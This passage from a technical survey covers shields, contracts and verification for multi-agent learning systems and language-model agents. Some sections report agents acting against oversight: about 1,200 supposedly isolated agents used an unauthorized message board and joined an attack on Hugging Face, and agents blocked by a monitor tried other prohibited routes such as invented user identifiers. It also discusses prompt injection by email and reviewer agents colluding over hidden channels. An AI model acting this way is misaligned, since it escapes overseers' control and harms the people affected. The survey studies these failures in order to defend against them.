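| Each mask safe against any teammate | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |

A rectangle in this example contains one, two or four joint actions, so no pair of masks can keep exactly the three safe ones. Masks that guarantee safety whatever the teammate does keep only one of the three. If the team's reward is highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0, these masks exclude the best safe joint action.

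The strictest masks, like stricter norms, tolerate more non-compliance. They prevent (1, 1) even if one of the two agents ignores its mask, whereas the larger rectangles are safe only if the agent meant to give way does so.

The loss can grow with the number of agents. If at most one of n agents may act at a time, n + 1 of the 2^n joint actions are safe. Two agents with "act" in their masks could act together, so at most one agent can have a choice. The largest safe rectangle therefore contains two joint actions, however large n is. With ten agents, 11 of the 1,024 joint actions are safe, and separate masks keep at most two of them. If up to k agents may act, the largest safe rectangle has 2^k joint actions. For k = 3 and ten agents, that is 8 of the 176 safe joint actions.

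How many safe joint actions the agents lose depends on the shape of the safe set. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mention a rule that an even number of agents must choose a certain action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 joint actions are safe. But any agent free to choose either action could make the number odd, so separate masks must fix every agent's action, which leaves only one joint action.

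The two purchasing agents with a shared balance of 100 lose less to local filters. If they pay whole amounts from 0 to 100, 5,151 pairs of payments stay within the balance. A fixed budget of 50 each keeps 51 × 51 = 2,601 of these pairs, the most that any two masks can keep while ruling out overspending. But neither agent can then pay 80, even when the other has nothing to buy.

Masks can change from one step to the next, so agents with synchronized clocks can take turns. Each of ten agents could then act every tenth step, but would have to wait for its turn even if no other agent had an action to take.

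### Enlarging the masks one action at a time

Melcer and colleagues start from a finished central shield and split it into local ones. For each state of the central shield and each observation the agents may make there, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose any joint action that the central shield allows, and give each agent a mask containing only its part of this joint action.
2. Take an action that is not yet in some agent's mask, and list all the joint actions that adding it would make possible.
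3. Add the action if the central shield allows all of these joint actions. Otherwise reject it.
4. Continue until every action of every agent has had its turn.

In the example with two choices, suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0). Adding 1 to agent 1's mask makes (1, 0) possible, which is safe. Adding 1 to agent 2's mask would then make (0, 1) possible, but also (1, 1), which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it. If the algorithm had considered agent 2 first, agent 2 could choose 1 and agent 1 would be limited to 0. The starting action and the order in which the algorithm considers agents determine which agent has priority when their choices conflict. An agent with priority still can't leave another without a safe action, because the central shield already excludes such situations.

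The masks must also come from the same rectangle. Each agent keeps its own copy of the shield's state and updates it without being told what the others did. If the copies diverge, agent 1 might expect agent 2 to give way while agent 2 expects the opposite, and both could then choose 1. Step 3 therefore also rejects an action if it would leave the agents unable to work out the next shield state from what they observe.

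Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used for central shields. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per shield state, and the local masks kept 22.07. In a second test, where the agents had momentum and had to brake in time, the masks kept 20.81 of the 21.67 joint actions that the central shield allowed. These averages probably understate the masks' effect, since they include states in which the agents are far apart. When the agents are close, the masks let at most one of them move into a contested area.

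Agents with either kind of shield never collided. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind consistently earned more on the grid maps, but agents with local shields earned less than those with the central shield in six of eight comparisons, which covered four maps with fixed and random starting positions. In three of those six, the gap was at least five points out of roughly 80 to 90.

When agents had momentum and could observe only relative positions, they earned 80.5 points from random starts with local masks and 70.8 with a central shield. Unshielded agents earned 33.2 and had about 116 safety violations in 100 episodes. A later paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), suggests why local masks can match a central shield. A central shield may allow an action at one moment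 and replace it at the next because of something the agent can't observe, which makes learning harder. Local masks avoid this because they always treat the same observation in the same way.

The main drawback is that someone has to compute the central shield first. Even for two agents on a grid, the synthesis tool produced a shield with 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable ones. When the agents had momentum, the shield had 170,348 states.

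### Contracts in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by computing each agent's shield separately, from a model of only what that agent observes. Their main example is a platoon of cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, and an agent drives each of the others. Every second, each agent accelerates by 2 m/s², brakes by 2 m/s² or keeps its speed. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Cars that collide are damaged and come to a standstill.

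Only the rearmost car can have a shield that maintains its distance to the car in front. Any other car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and once damaged it can't control its distance to the car in front, so no choice of actions is certain to keep it safe. Letting it observe the car behind doesn't help, because it still can't control that car.

The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind won't hit it, since that car's shield guarantees this. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the cars can be handled in order from back to front, as in the chain rule for contracts.

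For the general method, the designer gives each agent i a safety property φ_i such that all these properties together imply the global one. An agent may rely only on the properties of agents with lower numbers. Its shield is computed in three steps:

1. Remove from the model every step that the most permissive shield for φ_1, …, φ_{i−1} would forbid.
2. Reduce the remaining model to agent i's own actions and what it observes.
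3. Compute an ordinary shield for φ_i in the reduced model. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that fits it satisfies φ_i.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that these shields enforce every φ_i if all of them exist and together leave at least one joint action in every state. The earlier agents' actual shields allow no actions beyond those the most permissive shield allows, so agent i never encounters a step that its own shield did not account for.

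Step 3 is needed because a choice can be safe with one teammate action and unsafe with another. If each agent in the example with two choices counted 1 as safe because (1, 0) or (0, 1) is safe, both could choose 1, which is unsafe. A contract can prevent this by making agent 1 guarantee that it chooses 0, after which agent 2 needs no restriction. This keeps only two of the three safe joint actions. The contract determines which rectangle the agents get, but it can't keep all three.

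Synthesizing local shields takes much less computation than synthesizing a central one. With only three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped synthesizing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the original 200-metre maximum, one local shield took 6.5 seconds. All agents have the same kind of observations and the same task, so copies of this shield also work for a platoon of ten cars.

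### Training agents one after another

The shields also make training easier. They stop a car from being hit by the cars behind it, so its experience depends only on the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues can therefore train the agents in a cascade, starting with the car directly behind the front car and moving backwards, even though the guarantees run from the back of the platoon to the front.

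When a car trains, the cars ahead already have their final policies and the cars behind don't affect what it observes, so it trains under the same conditions it will face later. The drawback is that each car optimizes only its own objective, so it has no reason to brake gently for the cars behind it.

In the test with ten cars, each agent's penalty was the sum of its distances to the car in front over 100 seconds. Shielded agents that acted at random had an average total penalty of 71,871. A single shielded policy that controlled all nine cars did only slightly better, probably because it had too many joint states and actions to learn from. Cascading training reduced the total penalty to 26,435.

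Brorholt and colleagues also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, and penalized them for every step in an unsafe state. The best of these policies had a cost of only 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. MAPPO's results varied widely, and costs often exceeded 100,000 even at the end of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shields, because the cascading agents also used a different learning algorithm and MAPPO ran with default settings.

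The second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units, which supply each other and two consumers. No unit's storage may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. One of these two units can't guarantee this alone, because its outside provider may deliver less than the consumer takes. The designers therefore required every unit to keep some material in storage, so that later units could rely on earlier ones. Computing all the local shields took less than a second. Cascading training reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

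Both examples have a natural order, and people chose the guarantees by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable guarantees an art and leave automating it to future work. Their rule also does not apply when two agents must rely on each other.

### Contracts that rely on each other

Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on one another's promises by checking all the promises at once. A contract gives each agent one obligation, which is a safety property about facts assigned to that agent. Each agent may assume that the others meet their obligations.

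One of their test environments, Pressure Plate, shows the benefit. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must have a way back through any door it has entered. If its mask had to be safe whatever the other agents did, the runner could never go through a door, because an agent might step off its plate. Under the contract, the two door holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's mask can let it cross.

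In another environment, Connector, each agent has a reserved route that must stay clear. An agent can't force others off its route, so the requirement can be met only if the others promise to stay off it.

To check a contract, a program builds a contract product. Its states have the form x = (s, q_1, …, q_n), where s is the state of the environment and q_i is the state of an automaton that monitors agent i's obligation. This automaton enters a bad state once the obligation has failed for good. The program starts with W_0, the set of all these states, and repeats

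W_{k+1} = {x : no q_i is bad, and some non-empty rectangle R has Post(x, a) ⊆ W_k for every a in R}

until the set stops shrinking. As with an ordinary shield, Post(x, a) contains the states that may follow x after the joint action a. The result W is the greatest fixed point of this operation. The contract is certified if its obligations together imply the global safety property and the start state lies in W.

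A single joint action is a rectangle, so W contains the same states that a central shield for the same contract would keep. Requiring rectangles therefore limits which actions the agents can choose in these states, but does not make any more states unsafe. In each state of W, the program picks a suitable rectangle with masks as large as possible and gives each agent its side of the rectangle as its mask.

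Safety follows by the same induction as for an ordinary shield. Whatever the agents choose from their masks, the joint action lies in the certified rectangle, so the next state is also in W. The circular assumptions cause no problem because no obligation can fail while the system stays in W.

### Choosing among certified contracts

A task may have several certified contracts, and the one with the largest masks is not necessarily the best. Large masks can allow many useless actions and still exclude the most rewarding joint action. A stricter contract can also help the agents learn to coordinate.

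Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options whose payoffs it has to learn by trying them. Here, the agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records the team's average reward. After trying every contract once, it picks the contract C with the highest value of

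μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C)

where μ_C is the average reward under C, N_C is the number of blocks with C, and N is the total number of blocks, counted as at least 1. Older blocks count for less, because the agents' policies change as they learn. The second term favours contracts that have had few recent trials, and β controls how strongly.

Even if some certified contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the bandit algorithm and the learning agents are not guaranteed to find that policy. Every contract in the library is safe, however, so a bad choice can only reduce the reward.

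The tests covered six environments with 15 variants of learning algorithms and three runs per setting. The table shows how many contracts the search considered and certified.

| Environment | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,097 | 390 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 1,369 | 16 |
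| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 |

In Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no ordinary local shields exist for the chosen safety property. In the other three environments, agents with contracts earned more than agents with ordinary local shields and nearly as much as jointly controlled agents with a central shield.

These results support using contracts more than they support using the bandit algorithm. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, so the algorithm had nothing to choose between. No environment had more than two contracts with obligations stricter than the global requirement. Each test had only two or three controlled agents. The contract product includes the full state of the environment, so it faces the same growth that Brorholt and colleagues avoid by computing shields from each agent's own observations. The reported training times exclude the time to build the library.

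### What has to hold for the masks to be safe

Adalat and colleagues' proof applies to the real system only if the model includes every outcome that matters for safety, as it must for any shield. The model must also be finite and correctly represent every fact mentioned in the obligations. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

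In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn a shield for cases where nobody can provide a model or a safety specification. The induction proof assumes a known model and a known set of safe states, so it doesn't apply to a learned shield.

Agents may switch contracts only between episodes, and they must all switch together. Suppose agent 1 follows a contract in which agent 2 always chooses 0, while agent 2 already follows one in which agent 1 always chooses 0. Both contracts are safe, but each agent's mask now contains 1, so the agents can choose the unsafe joint action (1, 1). Even a simultaneous switch can be unsafe during an episode, because the current state may lie outside the new contract's set W. The agents therefore need some communication between episodes during training, but not while they act.

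Finally, each agent must be able to compute its own mask from the active contract and what it has observed so far, without knowing the other agents' masks. This condition is hard to meet when agents observe different things.

### Agents with different observations

Melcer and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an example with two agents and two actions. In one state the agents must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 has to respond differently in the two states, which it can't do. If the designer fixes agent 2's action, agent 1 can choose the safe action in each state. Both designs use safe rectangles in each state, but the agents can follow only the second, given what they observe.

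An agent that can't tell several states apart may take only the actions that its mask permits in all of them. A bad choice of rectangles can leave these masks with no action in common. The number of ways to choose one rectangle per state grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The conditions require one rectangle for each state and at least one permitted action for every observation.

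Finding local shields for agents with different observations is undecidable in general. This method always terminates, but it may fail even when suitable shields exist.

In the hardest test, two agents move on a grid and must not collide. They have to move at every step and can see only adjacent squares unless one switches on a flashlight. The light reveals the other agent within five squares for one step and then has to recharge. Only the method with the SAT solver found local shields for this test. The table shows average rewards for some of the settings, with safety violations per 100 episodes in brackets for unshielded agents. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations.

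| Grid | Recharge setting | Local, no memory | Local, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |

On the small grid, the local shields reduced reward far more when the flashlight took longer to recharge, because each agent spent more time not knowing where the other was. Memory helped because an agent that had just seen the other could rule out a collision for a short time afterwards. On the large grid, agents with memory outperformed those with a central shield, but the results for the central shield varied widely between runs.

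*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields more memory. The designer writes a process, with branches and loops, that lists which sets of states the system may enter next. A program turns this process into one automaton for each agent. Each automaton tracks every situation that fits its agent's observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

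Local filters can work even for agents that observe nothing. In one example, two blind robots must reach their targets without colliding. The designer specifies a sequence of safe positions, and each robot follows its part by counting steps. A model checker confirmed that the probability of a collision is zero whatever policies the robots use.

Yang and Yoshida also tested two general processes on small grids. The cautious process only requires the next state to be safe. The branching process has a separate branch for each combination of the agents' possible observations, which usually leaves them more actions. The table shows results for the branching process on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where agents chose actions at random from their masks. The observation radius is the distance an agent can see, and a shield fails when it leaves an agent with no action.

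| Agents | Shield | Observation radius | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | branching | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | branching | 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | branching | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | none | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | branching | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | branching | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

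The cautious process never failed and prevented every collision, but it mostly kept the agents where they were. Two agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs, and three agents in less than 1%.

A shield failure leaves an agent without a permitted action, so something outside the shield has to decide what it does next. In these tests, a safe joint action was always available, because agents that all stand still can't collide. The failures therefore seem to come from how the program chooses rectangles. It picks the largest one for each situation separately, so when an agent can't tell situations apart, its masks for them may have no action in common. Yang and Yoshida suggest using a SAT solver for this choice in future work.

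## Where the guarantee depends on the learned component

Local masks keep agents safe under any policy, provided that something outside the agents applies the masks. If the masks are only an instruction in a prompt, the safety proof doesn't cover an agent that ignores it. The same distinction applies to every method described so far. Most give some guarantees that hold for any policy, because an outside mechanism blocks the harmful action, and others that hold only if the learned component behaves as assumed.

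| Mechanism | Holds for any policy | Depends on the component |
|---|---|---|
| Lock or counter in a product | Shared events occur only in permitted combinations | A robot inside the passage eventually leaves |
| Supervisor or harness | Disabled events do not occur | The agents finish their task |
| Permissions and norms | Prohibitions that a monitor enforces | Prohibitions backed only by sanctions |
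| Divided protocol | Message order, if ordinary programs send the messages | Message order, if agents decide when to send |
| Contract | Guarantees that a filter or monitor enforces | All other guarantees |
| Shield or local masks | Executed actions never make a violation unavoidable | The agents reach their goals |
| Penalty or limit on average cost | Nothing | The cost |

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) relies as much as possible on outside enforcement. Before an agent can call a tool, it must supply a formal proof that the call respects a contract in every case that a model of the tool allows. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is valid. The agent may need a lot of computation to find a proof, but checking one is easy.

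In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Once it has committed 900 euros, it can't book a hotel for 1,200, because no valid proof exists that the total stays within 2,000. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock also rejects that call for lack of a valid proof, without having to recognize the email as an attack.

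Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, even a malicious one, under assumptions about the tools, the Airlock and the agent's isolation. A learned component still affects what the contract means, because the hotel ratings come from a language model that both parties accept as an expert. The guarantee therefore covers the recorded rating, not the quality of the hotel.

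### Reading an output as an event

A monitor checks events, but a language-model agent produces text, which a program has to translate into events. If the program translates the text incorrectly, the monitor can approve a harmful action, as can happen with Gu and Zhu's harness for tool calls.

Even a correctly read call can contain false information. If a rule requires authentication before access to an account, an agent that authenticates with an invented customer number satisfies the rule unless the monitor looks the number up. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, compares seven systems that verify or restrict agents. Six don't address whether credentials are genuine, and the seventh does so only partly.

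A language model can also introduce errors when it translates rules into formal notation. On a benchmark for translating planning problems, GPT-4o wrote valid notation in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations were correct. The best specially trained model reached 34.2% correct. In a separate test on temporal logic, letting a user clear up ambiguities raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1%. These figures come from older models, so they are a poor guide to current error rates. But a program that checks only whether the notation is valid would still miss incorrect translations from newer models.

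### Events that nobody listed

The unauthorized message board mentioned earlier, which about 1,200 agents used, appeared in July 2026 while OpenAI was running many agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from each other. Many of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

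A formal model of isolated agents would contain no events for such messages, which matters more for some guarantees than for others. If a safety proof covers every order in which the agents can take their listed actions, it already covers the orders they might choose after talking to each other. For example, a lock that no robot can bypass still works if the robots coordinate.

An unlisted channel undermines guarantees that depend on what an agent doesn't know. For example, two agents that should review a payment independently can use it to agree on their answers beforehand. Agents can also use the channel to share ways of taking actions that the model doesn't contain, which has a similar effect to a capability combination missing from a designer's list.

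Blocking everything that isn't explicitly allowed can only stop actions that pass through the monitor. The Airlock is meant to make every action do so by making the contract's tools the agent's only connection to the outside world. Its guarantee therefore depends on the agent actually being isolated, as OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be.

### Environments that the model leaves out

A shield can fail without any change in the agent's policy. The shield for the water tank allowed opening the valve at 93 litres. If the inflow can reach 2.5 litres per second instead of the modelled 2, the level can rise to 100.5 litres before the valve closes, which breaks the limit of 100. The proof is still correct for the modelled tank, but it doesn't apply to the real one.

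*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) distinguishes two ways a deployed agent can leave the conditions under which it was certified. Its surroundings can change (environmental drift), or its language model can produce kinds of plans that it didn't produce before (generative drift).

A sufficiently loose model can cover generative drift. For example, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify as a finite-state machine in which the language model is a nondeterministic oracle. As with the loose robot models, a safety proof then covers unseen plans, but not changes in a tool's behaviour.

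In a multi-agent system, each agent is part of the others' environment. Suppose one car's shield assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s². If engineers retrain the car ahead and let it brake at 4 m/s², the shield may no longer be safe, even though nobody has changed the car that uses it.

### Assumptions that expire with retraining

Retraining a component can invalidate an assumption that engineers tested on its old policy. With contracts, they need to retest only the retrained component, but that isn't enough if the assumption rests on measurements of how several components behave together.

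In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. One agent passed its work to the other, and a program checked whether each had kept the strict rules of its contract. In a preregistered test with 18,000 tasks, two copies of the same small Mistral model both failed 90.0% of the tasks that at least one failed.

Replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced this overlap. Choosing two different models from separate companies, rather than from the same company, made no further significant difference. A measured rate of joint failure therefore applies only to the models tested. Upgrading one of them can change the rate even if the new model meets the same contract.

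### Progress that nobody can force

A mechanism that blocks actions can't make an agent do something useful instead. Dantas and colleagues describe a study by Sah and colleagues in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of prohibited actions on a customer-service benchmark. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they often tried other prohibited routes, such as inventing user identifiers.

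The study tested only two fairly small models, and the survey rates the certainty of its result as very low. The loss is not inevitable, since Xiao and colleagues found almost no drop in permitted tasks completed when their contract monitor supervised a more capable model on a different benchmark. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it. With GPT-5, this raised the share of calls that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of useful task outcomes from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results describe particular models in tests, so they don't prove that a model will finish its next task.

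A mechanism can guarantee progress if it can take the necessary step itself. In the travel example, the Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros and returns it to the family if the agent hasn't completed the job within 30 days. This guarantees that the contract ends, even if the family doesn't get its trip.

Deadlines are more dangerous when the next step depends on what the agent has done. A lock that expires after a minute would let robot 2 enter even if robot 1 never reported leaving. If robot 1 were still inside, the robots could collide.

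### Learning an assumption from queries

When no mechanism can enforce an assumption, engineers need evidence that the component meets it. One way to get this evidence is to learn an automaton of the component's behaviour. The standard algorithm, L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, uses two kinds of questions:

- A membership query asks whether the component can perform a given run.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton allows exactly the component's runs. If it doesn't, the answer includes a run on which the two differ.

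L* treats two runs as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that is possible after one but not after the other. For robot 1, the event enter_1 is possible after ask_1 but not at the start, so the start and the point after ask_1 must be different states. After ask_1 and then enter_1, only leave_1 is possible, which gives a third state. After leave_1, the robot can do exactly what it could do at the start, so the only other state needed is one for impossible runs. L* needs at most as many equivalence queries as the smallest correct automaton has states.

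Engineers can try to answer a membership query for a trained robot by putting it through the run. They normally can't answer an equivalence query, so they test the proposed automaton on many runs instead. If the robot behaves differently after its thousandth trip, shorter tests will miss the difference. A policy that chooses at random is also hard to test, because a run that didn't occur in one trial may occur in the next.

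Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu used L* in 2003 to find the intermediate condition R in the chain rule for contracts. Here both components have models, so a model checker can answer L*'s queries. It checks whether R is strong enough for the second component to guarantee G, and whether the first component guarantees R. Each failed check produces a run that either corrects R or shows that the complete system violates G.

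Engineers can first work out what the rest of the system needs from a neural network that interprets camera images. Suppose a car must brake fully whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres, and its controller brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 25 metres. The network then only has to give an estimate below 25 whenever the true distance is at most 20. A large error about an obstacle 100 metres away would not violate this requirement, though it might cause needless braking. *ScenicProver* cites work by Astorga and colleagues (2023) on learning contracts for perception components. Such a contract makes the requirement precise, but engineers still have to find out how reliably the network meets it.

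### Contracts with a measured probability

*ScenicProver*, a tool for verifying systems with learned components, gives each contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds. The evidence can be a formal proof, a series of simulated tests or an assumption that the user enters. A checked proof gives a bound of 1. For tests, the tool applies a standard statistical formula to the number of successes. If all n tests succeed, the bound at confidence level c is

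p = (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 tests without a failure give a lower bound of about 99.3% on the success rate. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a million at the same confidence would take about 6.9 million tests without a failure.

The first case study is an emergency braking system with a radar sensor, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera comes with no guarantee. The braking system uses the median of the three distance estimates.

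If the radar and laser estimates are both accurate to within a certain error, the median of the three estimates is too, whatever the camera's estimate is. The median is either one of the two accurate estimates or a camera estimate that lies between them. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds for any learned camera system, and engineers could retrain the system without repeating this part of the proof.

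These conditions cover 35% of the simulated cases, so the tool can spend all its testing time on the remaining 65%. In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and proofs and assumptions cover 53% of cases. The table compares the resulting bounds with those from testing the whole system without using the sensor guarantees, after eight hours of simulation in each case.

| System | Confidence | Whole-system testing | Proofs, assumptions and tests |
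|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 99.8% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 99.9% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the braking system, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours. That bound, 94.59%, still allows for failure in about one of every 18 simulated cases. One percentage point of this allowance comes from assuming that full braking works as specified at least 99% of the time.

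The improvement depends on the sensor guarantees being true. For the drone, the tool also relies on an assumption about how closely it follows its commands in wind. The proof that the drone keeps approaching a wall when it is too far away depends on this assumption as well as on the controller. All the bounds apply to finite simulated runs with a chosen mix of conditions. The researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

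Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. The researchers spent considerable time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand. Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and the proof assistant Lean checked them. If Lean's checker works correctly, an error by the language model could delay a proof but could not get an invalid one accepted.

### How small failure rates add up

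When two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p_1 and p_2, *ScenicProver* concludes that both hold with a probability of at least p_1 + p_2 − 1. More generally, the probability that at least one contract fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. For ten contracts that each hold with probability 0.99, this gives

1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90

The bound holds regardless of how the failures are related. The probability that all ten contracts hold is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, if the failures are independent, and 0.99 if all ten always fail together.

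Repeated steps have a larger effect. Suppose the program that reads an agent's outputs makes an error with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of earlier steps. The probability of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the learned component misreads one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one misreading is about 3% over 30 steps and about 63% over 1,000. A short test can therefore give a misleading impression of a long task. Keeping the probability below 1% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Not every misreading causes harm, but an attacker may be able to produce the harmful ones deliberately.

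Correlated failures matter most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 5% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of tasks. With the 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 4.7%, or 19 times as many, so the reviewer would add very little protection.

The same correlation helps when every agent has to succeed. In this example, both agents would succeed on about 94.7% of tasks, compared with 90.25% if their failures were independent. When failures are positively correlated, assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of tasks and overestimates the reliability of backups and reviewers.

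A lower bound on overall reliability that assumes nothing about correlation can be useless. For four components that each succeed 75% of the time, the bound is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often groups of components succeed together. An optimization program then finds the lowest overall reliability consistent with these measurements and their margins of error. For one system with four stages, the bound rose from 24.6% to 41.2% when they used fourteen measured quantities instead of ten. The program has to consider 2^m combinations of success and failure for m components, so it requires a lot of computation for large teams.

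### Proofs for teams of language-model agents

The survey by Dantas and colleagues also covers how much harder verification becomes when several agents act together. A program can check a single agent's model against properties in CTL, a standard temporal logic, in time polynomial in the size of the model. For several composed agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, as is finding a common run of several automata. The survey describes this as strictly harder than the single-agent case, which most computer scientists expect to be true but nobody has proved.

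Questions about strategy, such as whether two purchasing agents can together force an overdraft whatever a third agent does, can be harder still. If all agents can observe the full joint state, a program can answer basic strategic questions in time polynomial in the size of the joint model. If each agent observes only part of the state but remembers everything it has observed, the general problem is undecidable. The survey describes this as the realistic case for language-model agents, which can't normally observe each other's internal reasoning. A program can still check a safety property of a finite model by searching the joint states that the agents can reach.

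Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues survey, only two verify systems of several agents, and both combine the whole system into one automaton. The survey concludes that no study provides a general compositional method for arbitrary multi-agent systems. This conclusion needs to be compared with other work, because the systematic search ended in May 2026 and a later check found ten relevant earlier papers it had missed.

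Several newer methods derive guarantees for teams, but each has a narrow scope. Adalat and colleagues certify contracts that rely on each other, but only for safety properties and with a finite model of the whole environment. Klukas and Neary combine success probabilities for teams that attempt one event at a time. Bhardwaj and colleagues bound a team's reliability without assuming independence, but only for the models and tasks they measured. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their method only for one agent under one contract.

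Bollig and colleagues' message workflows come closest to a general method for language-model agents, but they guarantee only message order and freedom from deadlock. The survey's conclusion therefore still seems right for safety properties in general.

Messages between agents are particularly difficult. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* limits its framework to single agents and points out that one agent's text can corrupt another's reasoning even if no single instruction is openly malicious. It proposes tracing each instruction back to a verified human. This tracing would show who authorized a request, but an authorized agent could still pass on a wrong account balance.
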